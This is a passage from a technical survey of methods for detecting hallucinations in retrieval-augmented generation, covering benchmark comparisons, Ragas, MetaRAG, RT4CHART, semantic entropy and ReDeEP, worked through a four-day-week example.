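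*Published benchmark results*, a page of tests from a software library, lists a cost of about $0.0002 per answer for HHEM and about $0.05 for a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge. On RAGTruth, HHEM had an AUROC of 0.813 and the judge had 0.846. The judge labelled only 300 responses, so a gap this small could be due to chance.

HHEM also measures faithfulness, but the comparison is based on correctness. If HHEM gave a low score to the true sentence about Iceland in the four-day-week example, that would count against it, even though it had worked as Vectara intended.

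### The Ragas faithfulness score

Sardana and Mueller did not test Ragas, which uses a language model to split an answer into claims and check each one against the passages. Its faithfulness score is the share of claims that the passages support.

Suppose each sentence in the four-day-week answer counts as one claim. The passages support A, contradict B and do not mention C. A strict judge also rejects D, "On balance, the trial succeeded", so the score is 1/4, or 0.25. A lenient judge accepts D as a fair inference from the rise in sales, so the score is 2/4, or 0.50. A developer who flags every answer below 0.50 would flag this one only if the judge is strict.

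The scores depend on how the model splits the text, too. If it divided the sentence about Iceland into two claims, the scores would fall to 0.20 and 0.40, even though the answer was the same. The score also gives the true statement about Iceland the same weight as the false one about waiting times.

Splitting can fail on very short answers. In *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, also published by Cleanlab, Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) found that the default version of Ragas returned no faithfulness score for 83.5% of the answers in FinanceBench, many of which are single numbers. It failed on 58.9% of the answers in DROP, another set with short answers, but on under 1% in RAGTruth. Goh and colleagues fixed nearly all the failures, partly by adding a full stop to answers that lacked one, but the fixes hardly improved detection on FinanceBench. Ragas is therefore easier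 to apply to the long answers that open-ended questions need, even though those answers contain more disputable claims like D.

### Results on the six datasets

Sardana and Mueller ran the LLM judge and TLM with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and scored every detector by AUROC, which is higher when incorrect answers get lower scores than correct ones. They present the scores in charts and describe which detectors did best:

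| Dataset | Questions | Type of answer | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Complex questions about financial reports | Definite | TLM and the LLM judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | Definite | TLM and the LLM judge |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic from Wikipedia passages | Definite | TLM, then the LLM judge |
| CovidQA | Facts from research on Covid-19 | Definite | TLM, then Prometheus and the LLM judge |
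| PubmedQA | Findings of medical studies | Definite if one accepts the study | Prometheus and TLM |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated subjects | Open-ended | Prometheus and TLM |

ELI5 is the only clearly open-ended dataset, and no detector did very well on it. DROP was also difficult, and only TLM and the LLM judge were of much use on it, perhaps because the other detectors were worse at arithmetic.

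Surgeons might disagree about some PubmedQA questions, such as whether patients with myelomeningocele, a form of spina bifida, need surgery to free the spinal cord before an operation for scoliosis. But the dataset takes each question from the abstract of one study, and that abstract determines the answer. The detectors' high scores therefore don't show that they could handle a question on which several studies conflict.

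HHEM was not among the best detectors on any dataset. Lynx had results for only FinQA and ELI5, because its training data included the other four, and it did not lead on either.

TLM was one of the two best detectors on each of the six datasets. Cleanlab has an interest in that result. The code is public, so others can check the calculations, but they would also need to test TLM on data that Cleanlab did not choose. TLM had already come first on four of the six datasets in the comparison by Goh and colleagues, so those four were not a new test.

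Patronus AI's results for its Lynx detector raise the same concern. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the detector and HaluBench, a test of 15,000 examples, and reported that the detector beat GPT-4o on that test. Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* reports that a later, smaller version beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.2% on the same test. The four datasets that Sardana and Mueller excluded for Lynx all come from HaluBench, so some of Lynx's lead on HaluBench may reflect prior exposure to the material.

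### Why the comparison still needed correct answers

None of the five detectors needs a reference answer to run, but Sardana and Mueller needed every answer labeled correct or incorrect to calculate AUROC. Their results are therefore more informative about questions with definite answers, for which a developer could often have written a reference answer, than about questions with no single correct answer.

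The four-day-week example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a detector scores each sentence separately, and two managers label the same sentences. The scores are invented.

| Sentence | Detector's score | Label from the sales director | Label from the head of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sales per employee rose 3% | 0.9 | Correct | Correct |
| B. Support waiting times fell | 0.1 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
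| C. Iceland ran trials | 0.6 | Correct | Correct |
| D. On balance, the trial succeeded | 0.7 | Correct | Incorrect |

The detector's scores are the same in both cases, but AUROC changes with the labels. With the sales director's labels, the only incorrect sentence has the lowest score, so AUROC is a perfect 1.0. The head of support's labels give four pairs of an incorrect and a correct sentence. The detector ranks three of them correctly but scores D above C, so AUROC is 0.75.

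ELI5 has a similar problem. Its labels mark an answer as incorrect if it simplifies a subject so much that it becomes inaccurate, and reasonable people will disagree about when that happens. The poor results on ELI5 could come from weak detectors, disputable labels or both.

Labelling errors can change a score noticeably even when the questions are clear. Sardana and Mueller left out the rest of HaluBench because they found many such errors in it. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by randomly reversing 15% of the human labels in their corpus, which lowered an LLM judge's F1 from 0.69 to 0.61. The F1 fell less, to between 0.65 and 0.68, when they instead used labels from annotators who had disagreed with the final verdict.

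Labels from language models don't solve the problem. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judge whether cited evidence supported 160 sentences. The two models agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.83) but much less with human labels (about 0.47).

### Do detectors carry over to other tasks?

A developer who can't label many answers might choose whichever detector did best in a published comparison. The same three researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, tested how well this works by comparing eight automatic scorers on four datasets in which people had labelled whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. The table shows AUROC for three of the scorers and for Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

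| Dataset | NLI model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The NLI model was the best of the eight scorers on short claims but close to chance on LFQA. Long evidence may be part of the reason, since the evidence in LFQA averages 321 words, compared with 103 in AttributedQA. The same model did well on another dataset with long answers but short evidence, so long answers alone don't explain its poor result on LFQA.

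Choosing the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets and then using it on the fourth gave poor results. On average, its AUROC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for that dataset. Using the NLI model on every dataset would have worked better.

Claude Opus 4.8 was more consistent, but it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and was not always the best. The researchers tested it on only 120 sentences per dataset, and 15% of its responses contained no usable score. They recommend that developers compare detectors on human-labelled examples from their own application.

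*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on a wider range of tasks, using 17 datasets and answers from four language models. Most of these detectors use repeated answers or signals from inside the model. None was consistently best. On RAG answers, the detector MIND scored 0.79 and 0.84 for two Qwen models, the highest result for each, but only 0.65 and 0.63 for two Llama models. A detector that works well for one RAG system may therefore stop working well when the developer changes the system's language model.

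The results also varied with how definite the answers were. When the task was to choose and call the right software tool, the best detector for each model scored between 0.88 and 0.93. In summarisation, where many summaries can be good, no detector scored above 0.70 for any of the four models. Asking a model whether its own answer was true worked fairly well in mathematics, with scores from 0.76 to 0.82, but scores on RAG answers ranged from 0.54 to 0.73.

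These differences may partly come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using reference answers, a method that suits arithmetic better than summaries. *OpenHalDet* also excludes answers in which the model abstained, so it doesn't show whether a detector would wrongly flag an appropriate "I don't know".

*OpenHalDet* gave its trained detectors an advantage by training them separately on each dataset. Detectors face a harder test when they are applied to a new dataset without retraining. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), small classifiers trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another dataset, but 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain the drop.

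Detectors can do even worse on another model's answers. *CHORD* includes a pilot in which three trained detectors worked well on the model they were trained for but fell to nearly chance on others. Some detectors do carry over to new datasets. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector trained on trivia questions still averaged about 0.73 on DROP. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) compared detectors across the six parts of HaluBench and found that two carried over, while those that used particular parts of the model chosen on one dataset did not.

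### Newer judges and natural errors

Recent judges do well when researchers plant a clear error. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the passages for each of 275 questions. For example, they changed a reported 48% rise in attendance at US women's professional basketball games to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages, and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 80% to 88%. The judges were no more likely to miss a planted error in their own model's answers than in the others'.

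Those F1 scores probably understate how good the judges were. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, while the judges had to flag any error. When people reviewed 25 apparent false positives, they found no genuine false alarms. In each case, the judge had found another error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear.

The experiment can't show how the judges would treat real disagreement between sources. Some answers reported that the evidence was inconsistent, and the judges usually flagged them. This was often justified, because the inconsistency came from the researchers' changes, not the original passages. A developer would need to know whether the judges still flagged such answers when the sources really do disagree, for example on whether fasting helps people with diabetes.

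Errors that models make naturally are harder to find than planted ones. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on HaluEval, where a language model had written wrong answers on request, and it reached an F1 of 0.996. On three sets of RAG answers with natural errors, no detector they tested reached 0.70. A simple judge using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on their own corpus, at 0.694. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, so a developer whose system retrieves long documents should expect worse results. Newer models might do better, but Selvam and Ghosh tested only planted errors, so their study doesn't show whether they do.

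Tests on a single working assistant remain small. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a RAG assistant that answers students' questions about policy. Human raters and GPT-5.4 graded its answers from 0 to 2. For groundedness, their averages were almost the same, 1.63 and 1.67, but a weighted kappa of 0.40 shows that they often disagreed about individual answers. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher grades, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24, and kappa was only 0.14. They may have disagreed more about correctness partly because GPT-5.4 had only the retrieved text to judge from, which is enough to check whether an answer is grounded but may not be enough to tell whether it is correct.

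## MetaRAG and RT4CHART: testing each claim by transforming it

Most of the detectors compared so far check an answer as it is worded. MetaRAG (2025) rewrites each claim in several ways and tests whether the verdicts on the versions are consistent. RT4CHART (2026) tries to trace each claim to particular sentences in the retrieved passages. Both methods come from software testing, where a program's correct output is also often unknown. They test faithfulness, so in this section a hallucination is a claim that the retrieved passages do not support.

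### Testing a program whose correct output is unknown

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance must stay the same, so different distances prove that the program has a fault.

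MetaRAG and RT4CHART use metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input, knowing how this should affect the output, and then checks for that effect. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, consider the method well suited to language models because many tasks have several acceptable outputs. For example, a model that labels the sentiment of "The movie is good" should give the same label to "The movie is excellent". A tester can check this without deciding which label is right.

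Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. *Retromorphic Testing* (Yu, Mang et al., 2023) describes a program that converts a signal into its frequencies but has a mistyped coefficient. The test checks that adding a constant to the first input number adds the same constant to every output number. The faulty program does this, so the test misses the fault.

### MetaRAG's four steps

Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, apply the idea to the claims in a RAG answer:

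1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each stating one fact.
2. A model rewrites each claim N times with the same meaning ("synonyms") and N times with the opposite meaning ("antonyms"). For "Einstein was born in Germany", a synonym is "Germany is the country where Einstein was born" and an antonym is "Einstein was not born in Germany".
3. A verifier, also a language model, reads each version with the retrieved passages. It answers "yes" if they support the version, "no" if they contradict it, and "not sure" if they don't settle it.
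4. A program converts the verdicts into penalties and combines them into a score.

If the passages support the original claim, they should also support its synonyms and contradict its antonyms. The penalties are therefore reversed for antonyms:

| Verdict | Penalty for a synonym | Penalty for an antonym |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

The score for a claim is the average penalty over its 2N versions, and the score for the answer is that of its worst claim:

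claim score = (sum of synonym penalties + sum of antonym penalties) / 2N

answer score = highest claim score

The usual threshold for flagging an answer is 0.5. Using the highest claim score as the answer's score means that one unsupported claim can't be averaged away by many supported ones, but it also gives longer answers more chances to be flagged, as in the legal study.

### The four-day week, claim by claim

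Suppose MetaRAG writes one synonym and one antonym for each sentence in the four-day-week answer. A careful verifier would probably give these verdicts:

| Claim | Synonym and verdict | Antonym and verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sales per employee rose 3% | Each employee's sales went up by 3%: yes | Sales per employee did not rise 3%: no | 0 |
| B. Support waiting times fell | Customers waited less time for support: no | Support waiting times did not fall: yes | 1 |
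| C. Iceland ran public trials of shorter working hours | Public trials of shorter working hours took place in Iceland: not sure | Iceland ran no public trials of shorter working hours: not sure | 0.5 |
| D. On balance, the trial succeeded | Overall, the trial was a success: not sure | On balance, the trial did not succeed: not sure | 0.5 |

A and B are easy because the passages settle both versions of each claim. The whole answer scores 1 because of B.

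C and D are harder because the passages neither support nor contradict them. Both score exactly 0.5, which is the threshold, so the result depends on how the developer treats a tie. Sok and colleagues state the rule once as flagging scores above the threshold and once as flagging scores at or above it. If the assistant removed B, the first rule would pass the rest of the answer and the second would flag it.

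D can also score 0.5 when the passages contain evidence for both sides. A lenient verifier might accept that the trial succeeded, because sales rose, and also accept that it did not, because customers waited longer. The penalties would be 0 for the synonym and 1 for the antonym, which again average 0.5. The score doesn't distinguish this case from a claim that the passages never mention. If the verifier relied only on the sales figure, it would accept the synonym and reject the antonym, and D would score 0.

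Sok and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold of 0.3 for sensitive topics such as pregnancy or refugees' rights, though they have not tested it. That threshold would flag C and D regardless of how the developer treats ties. It would also flag most overall judgements that the passages don't state.

### Results on 67 answers

The three researchers work for Forvia, a maker of car parts, and tested MetaRAG on 67 answers drawn from 23 of the company's internal documents. Of these answers, 31 were labelled as hallucinated and 36 as acceptable. A language model proposed labels, and people then reviewed the answers and decided the final labels. The proposed labels may have influenced the reviewers, as GPT-4o's labels may have influenced the TREC assessors. The researchers also edited some answers, adding or removing unsupported details to balance the two groups. Planted errors tend to be easier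 to detect than natural ones, so the results may be too optimistic.

They tried 26 configurations with different models, numbers of rewrites and amounts of randomness. F1 ranged from 81.9% to 93.9%. The best configuration caught all 31 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 4 acceptable ones, for a precision of 88.5%. Because the annotators counted unmentioned claims as hallucinations, the perfect recall suggests that the program flagged scores of exactly 0.5.

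These figures are uncertain because the sample is small. Even with no misses among 31 hallucinated answers, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 89%, and the true precision could be anywhere from about 73% to 97%. Choosing the best of 26 configurations on the same answers also favours lucky results. Over five repeated runs, the chosen configuration averaged an F1 of 91.1%, while another averaged 94.0%. The repeats used the same 67 answers, so they measure how much the models' output varies, not how well MetaRAG would do on new answers.

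The study compares MetaRAG only with other versions of itself. The most useful comparison would be with a verifier that checks each original claim once. If the verifier were perfect, the rewritten versions would add no information, so rewriting helps only if it averages out the verifier's mistakes. It also takes a lot of computation. A typical answer had 83 tokens, but the best configuration used about 29,000 tokens to check one, partly because the verifier processes the passages again for every version. With five synonyms and five antonyms per claim, most configurations used 74,000 to 80,000.

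The penalties come from MetaQA, an earlier detector that Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*. MetaQA's verifier relies on what it learned in training. When Yu and colleagues adapted MetaQA to check answers against retrieved passages, it detected only 21.6% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth++ and 10.2% in RAGTruth-Enhance, the two relabelled versions of RAGTruth. MetaQA does not first split an answer into claims, so this result is not a direct test of MetaRAG, but it suggests that rewriting alone is not enough for long answers.

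### Tracing a claim back to the passages

RT4CHART uses a related idea called retromorphic testing. The tester leaves the input unchanged, passes the output through a second program that reverses the first, and compares the result with the original input. To test a program that calculates sines, for example, a tester can apply the inverse function to its output and check that the result is the original angle. In the signal example from *Retromorphic Testing*, this method exposes the faulty coefficient that the metamorphic test missed.

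A RAG system has no true inverse, since nobody can reconstruct the passages from an answer. Yu and colleagues replace the second program with a verifier that looks for the evidence behind each claim. The connection to inverse functions is therefore loose, and in practice RT4CHART is a careful form of claim checking. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits each sentence into self-contained claims without seeing the passages. It has to keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt.
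2. The verifier compares each claim with overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the passages. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or baseless for each block. One contradiction makes the provisional label "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting block is enough for "supported".
3. The verifier checks the claim again against the full text and identifies the sentences that support or contradict it. If the second stage found evidence in a particular block, the prompt includes that block as a hint.
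4. The program flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

The third stage matters when the evidence is spread out. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer claiming that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. When the source is split into two-sentence blocks, none contains all three facts, so the claim first appears baseless. The verifier finds support for it when it reads the whole text. The TREC assessors could not do this when they checked only the first citation.

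In the four-day-week example, RT4CHART would probably label A supported, B contradicted, and C and D baseless. It would also show the user the waiting times that contradict B. But like an NLI model, it would give C and D the same label.

The second stage also has trouble with contested questions. If one source reports that fasting helps people with diabetes and another disputes it, a claim of benefit gets the provisional label "contradicted", no matter how many sources support it. The verifier can correct this when it reads everything, but each claim still gets only one final label, and none of the labels means that the sources disagree.

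### RT4CHART's results

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both splitting and verification. The table shows their results for whole responses:

| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall / F1 (%) | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5 / 71.8 / 77.6 | 78.1 / 92.0 / 84.5 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 100 / 26.9 / 42.4 | 89.4 / 60.8 / 72.4 |
| MetaQA, adapted | 94.1 / 21.6 / 35.2 | 85.3 / 10.2 / 18.2 |

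RT4CHART's lead comes from higher recall. Nearly 59% of the responses in RAGTruth-Enhance contain a hallucination, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 74%. RT4CHART scores clearly higher than that, but HHEM does not.

Locating the error is harder. RT4CHART's F1 for spans was 40.4% on RAGTruth++ and 47.5% on RAGTruth-Enhance. It often flags a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong, which lowers precision.

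RT4CHART's separate stages help most with locating hallucinated spans. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini with a single prompt came within about five points of RT4CHART's response-level F1, but its span-level F1 was only 8.1%. Adding the check against the full text raised RT4CHART's response-level F1 from 74.0% to 77.6% on RAGTruth++ but made no overall difference on RAGTruth-Enhance.

RT4CHART identified only 40.9% of the responses that contained a contradiction. Even when it did, the evidence it returned only partly matched the sentences that the human reviewers had marked, with an F1 of 54.8%.

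The choice of model also affects performance more than Yu and colleagues suggest in calling it "broadly stable". Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised F1 from 77.6% to 88.7% on RAGTruth++ but lowered it from 84.5% to 79.5% on RAGTruth-Enhance. On RAGTruth-Enhance, GLM-4.7 found 99.2% of the hallucinated responses with a precision of 66.3%, which means it flagged almost nine in ten of all responses.

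### Errors in splitting, rewriting and verification

Neither method needs a reference answer, but both depend at each step on language models, which make mistakes. Only the claims that the splitter extracts get checked. MetaRAG prompts the splitter for "factual propositions", so a model could reasonably leave out D as an opinion. An answer containing only A and D would then score 0 even though its conclusion was never checked.

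Splitting an answer into claims can also separate a conclusion from its reasons. "The trial succeeded because sales matter more to us than waiting times" states a priority, but the claim "The trial succeeded" omits it. On question answering, splitting answers sentence by sentence rather than all at once raised RT4CHART's recall from 83.0% to 89.2% but lowered its precision from 75.5% to 73.5%.

MetaRAG's rewriter can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues show an example that begins with the false claim that humans use about 10% of their brains. One supposed antonym was that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which means the same thing. If this happened to a claim that the passages supported, the verifier would correctly answer "yes" and MetaRAG would add the maximum penalty. With two synonyms and two antonyms, one such mistake would raise the score from 0 to 0.25, and two would raise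 it to the threshold.

Smaller changes in meaning are harder to notice. "Excellent" can replace "good" when the task is to label sentiment, but "excellent evidence" is a stronger claim than "good evidence". The opposite of D is also unclear. "The trial failed" is a stronger claim than "The trial did not succeed", because a trial with mixed results may be neither a success nor a failure.

Finally, the verifier can be consistently wrong. If it classified the change from 4 to 6 minutes as an improvement, it would accept every synonym of B and reject every antonym, so B would score 0. MetaRAG's verifier can also accept a claim through "clear implication", so its verdict can depend on whether it treats a rise in sales as implying success. RT4CHART sometimes treats a hedged statement in the source as equivalent to a firm one in the answer. This is a serious weakness on contested questions, where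 an answer may present the findings of a few small studies as established fact.

### Changing the documents instead of the claims

MetaRAG transforms an existing answer, so it doesn't test how the RAG system would respond to different evidence. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) applies metamorphic testing to the system itself by altering the documents, the retrieved passages or the search settings and having the system answer again. The answer's meaning should stay the same after an irrelevant change, such as a few typos, but should change when new text contradicts the original fact.

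The researchers ran 28,500 of these tests on 300 questions from each of five datasets. On average, the system broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of tests, depending on the dataset and whether the change came before or after retrieval. Inserting a contradictory statement caused the most failures, at rates of up to 27.6%. An LLM judge compared the answers that were not simply numbers, and two of the researchers each agreed with it on 93–95% of a sample of 100.

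The researchers kept only questions that the system had first answered correctly, which makes an unexpected change easier to interpret as an error. This doesn't always work for questions with several acceptable answers. One question asked for "a significant obstacle" that a runner named Emily faced in marathon training. The system first named a minor ankle sprain. After the chunk boundaries shifted, it named balancing a full-time job with running. The researchers counted the change as a fault, but both answers seem acceptable.

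These tests require an answer either to stay the same or to change, but a contested question may need a weaker relation. Suppose a developer edits passage 2 so that support waiting times fall from 6 to 4 minutes, and leaves passage 1 alone. The evidence for success is now stronger, so the assistant's verdict on the four-day week should not become less favourable. The developer can check this without deciding whether the original trial succeeded.

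## Disagreement between samples and signals inside the model

MetaRAG and RT4CHART have a language model compare an answer with the retrieved passages. Other detectors study the model that wrote the answer, either by having it answer the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ, or by reading internal signals, the numbers it computes while it writes. The sampling methods below mostly treat a hallucination as a factual error, while the detectors that read internal signals test whether the answer is faithful to the passages.

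### Semantic entropy

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this variation to find "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

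Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. A program calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version computes it by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. A "discrete" version uses the share of samples in the group, so it needs only the sampled text.

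Suppose the ten answers form groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differ in meaning.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five datasets and six models, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning. However, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. The results therefore don't show how well the method works in RAG.

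Grouping the answers also requires judgement. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers agree. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives a similar example, in which "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse. It proposes taking such logical relations into account instead of only checking whether two answers mean the same thing.

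### Three good answers and one repeated mistake

Open-ended questions cause a deeper problem, because sampled answers can disagree even when each is defensible. Suppose the four-day-week assistant answers the manager's question ten times. Four answers call the trial a success because sales rose, three call it a failure because customers waited longer, and three call the result mixed. The entropy is 1.09, slightly higher than in the example above, yet a manager could defend every answer from the passages.

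If the assistant misreads passage 2 and states in all ten samples that support waiting times fell, the entropy is 0, so the false statement looks certain.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how much unclear questions and questions with several valid answers affect such methods. Each of its 539 sets contains three questions on the same subject. One has a single correct answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out key context, so the model should ask for clarification. Human annotators checked and often edited the questions, most of which GPT-5 had drafted.

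The researchers compared 16 methods on five models. Their score is 1 if a method would reject wrong answers before correct ones and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random:

| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One-answer and unclear questions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
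| Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity between samples | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every method's average score fell. With N equally likely valid answers, each has a probability of only 1/N, so a correct answer can look as doubtful as a guess. When questions were unclear, however, the models almost never asked for clarification, and they settled on one interpretation so consistently that their answers seemed more certain than ordinary wrong answers.

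On two of the five models, however, some methods did slightly better when there were several correct answers (4 of the 16 methods on one model and 7 on the other). The questions were short and factual, and a judge could check each answer against a list. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having several valid answers, but not the effect of disagreement over what the evidence means.

One possible remedy is to estimate separately whether a question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that this extra signal helps predict errors. Its models need training questions that people have labelled for ambiguity, and the researchers have not yet tried them with retrieved passages.

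### How often models repeat the same error

Mistakes like the repeated misreading of passage 2 are not unusual. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong nearly half the time when all the samples had the same meaning.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as those of smaller models, or slightly more common.

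Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that were the same in every sample. The low figures are almost inevitable, because the researchers selected those errors for their consistency. The more informative result is that other kinds of detector, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, also did worse on the consistent errors.

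Different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding internal signals from a second model therefore improved detection of these errors in every comparison that Tan and colleagues report. Sampling the first model more often would not help much to detect them, because it repeats the same error across samples.

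### Sampling in RAG and in long answers

Retrieved passages can make samples agree on a wrong answer. If all ten answers copy the wrong premiere date for *Prison Break* from the same web page, the entropy is 0. It is also 0 if the model always adds the same unsupported fact from memory, because the calculation doesn't compare the answers with the passages.

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions that a good uncertainty score should meet when a system adds passages to the prompt. For example, uncertainty should fall if a model correctly names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium and the passage confirms it, and rise if the model keeps answering "Wembley Stadium" although the passage contradicts it. None of the existing methods met all five, and they mostly violated three. Adjusting the scores for the relation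 between the answer and the passages improved error detection.

These five conditions assume that the passages are true and don't contradict one another. That is a reasonable starting point for questions about stadiums, but the sources on fasting and diabetes conflict. If half of them recommend fasting and half advise against it, the conditions don't determine how uncertain the model should be.

Length is another obstacle. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that longer answers from Llama-3.1-8B formed more groups, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Two long answers can agree on everything important and still not entail each other, because each includes a detail the other omits. If ten sampled answers each form their own group, the discrete score is always 2.30, so it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

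Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by sampling answers for each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims and labelled each as true or false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

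In the four-day-week example, repeated sampling would probably produce "3%" every time for the change in sales, but could produce different verdicts on whether the trial succeeded. Claim-level sampling could therefore show a reader which sentence depends on a judgement, provided the developer presents a high score as disagreement rather than proof of an error.

### ReDeEP: separating the passages from memory

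Some detectors look for signs that a model is relying on parametric knowledge instead of the passages. In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. Much of what a model learned in training seems to be stored in the feed-forward networks.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, define a score for each source of information:

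- The external context score takes the 10% of words in the passages that an attention head focuses on most. It measures how similar the model's internal representation of those words is to its representation of the word it is writing.
- The parametric knowledge score compares the model's predictions for the next word before and after a feed-forward network. A large change suggests that the network added knowledge from training.

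The researchers then chose the heads and later layers whose scores were most closely related to hallucination in RAGTruth. In simplified form, the detector calculates:

hallucination score = α × parametric knowledge − β × external context

The weights α and β are positive. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. The researchers then disturbed the selected heads and amplified the selected networks. The wording of faithful answers was less probable after these changes than after the same changes elsewhere in the model. This is better evidence of a causal role than correlation alone.

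The better version of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.746, 0.824 and 0.752 on RAGTruth for three Llama models, about 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing detector. The comparison with sampling methods is less reliable because four detectors, including the sampling method SelfCheckGPT, have identical scores for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on both datasets, which is probably a copying error.

When Ding and colleagues tested ReDeEP on summaries, most of its flags were false positives, so the signal may be real but too weak for a developer to act on.

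Sun and colleagues limit their study to cases where the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. If a passage is wrong, an answer that copies it will probably get a low hallucination score even though it is wrong. The detector might also give too high a score to an overall judgement such as "On balance, the trial succeeded". Neither passage contains that sentence, and the model has to weigh sales against waiting times to write it. The detector might score that weighing as reliance on memory, though nobody has tested it on such sentences.

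### The internal reasoning graph

The score ReDeEP gives an answer doesn't show where a particular sentence came from. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces each part of an answer back to the text that influenced it.

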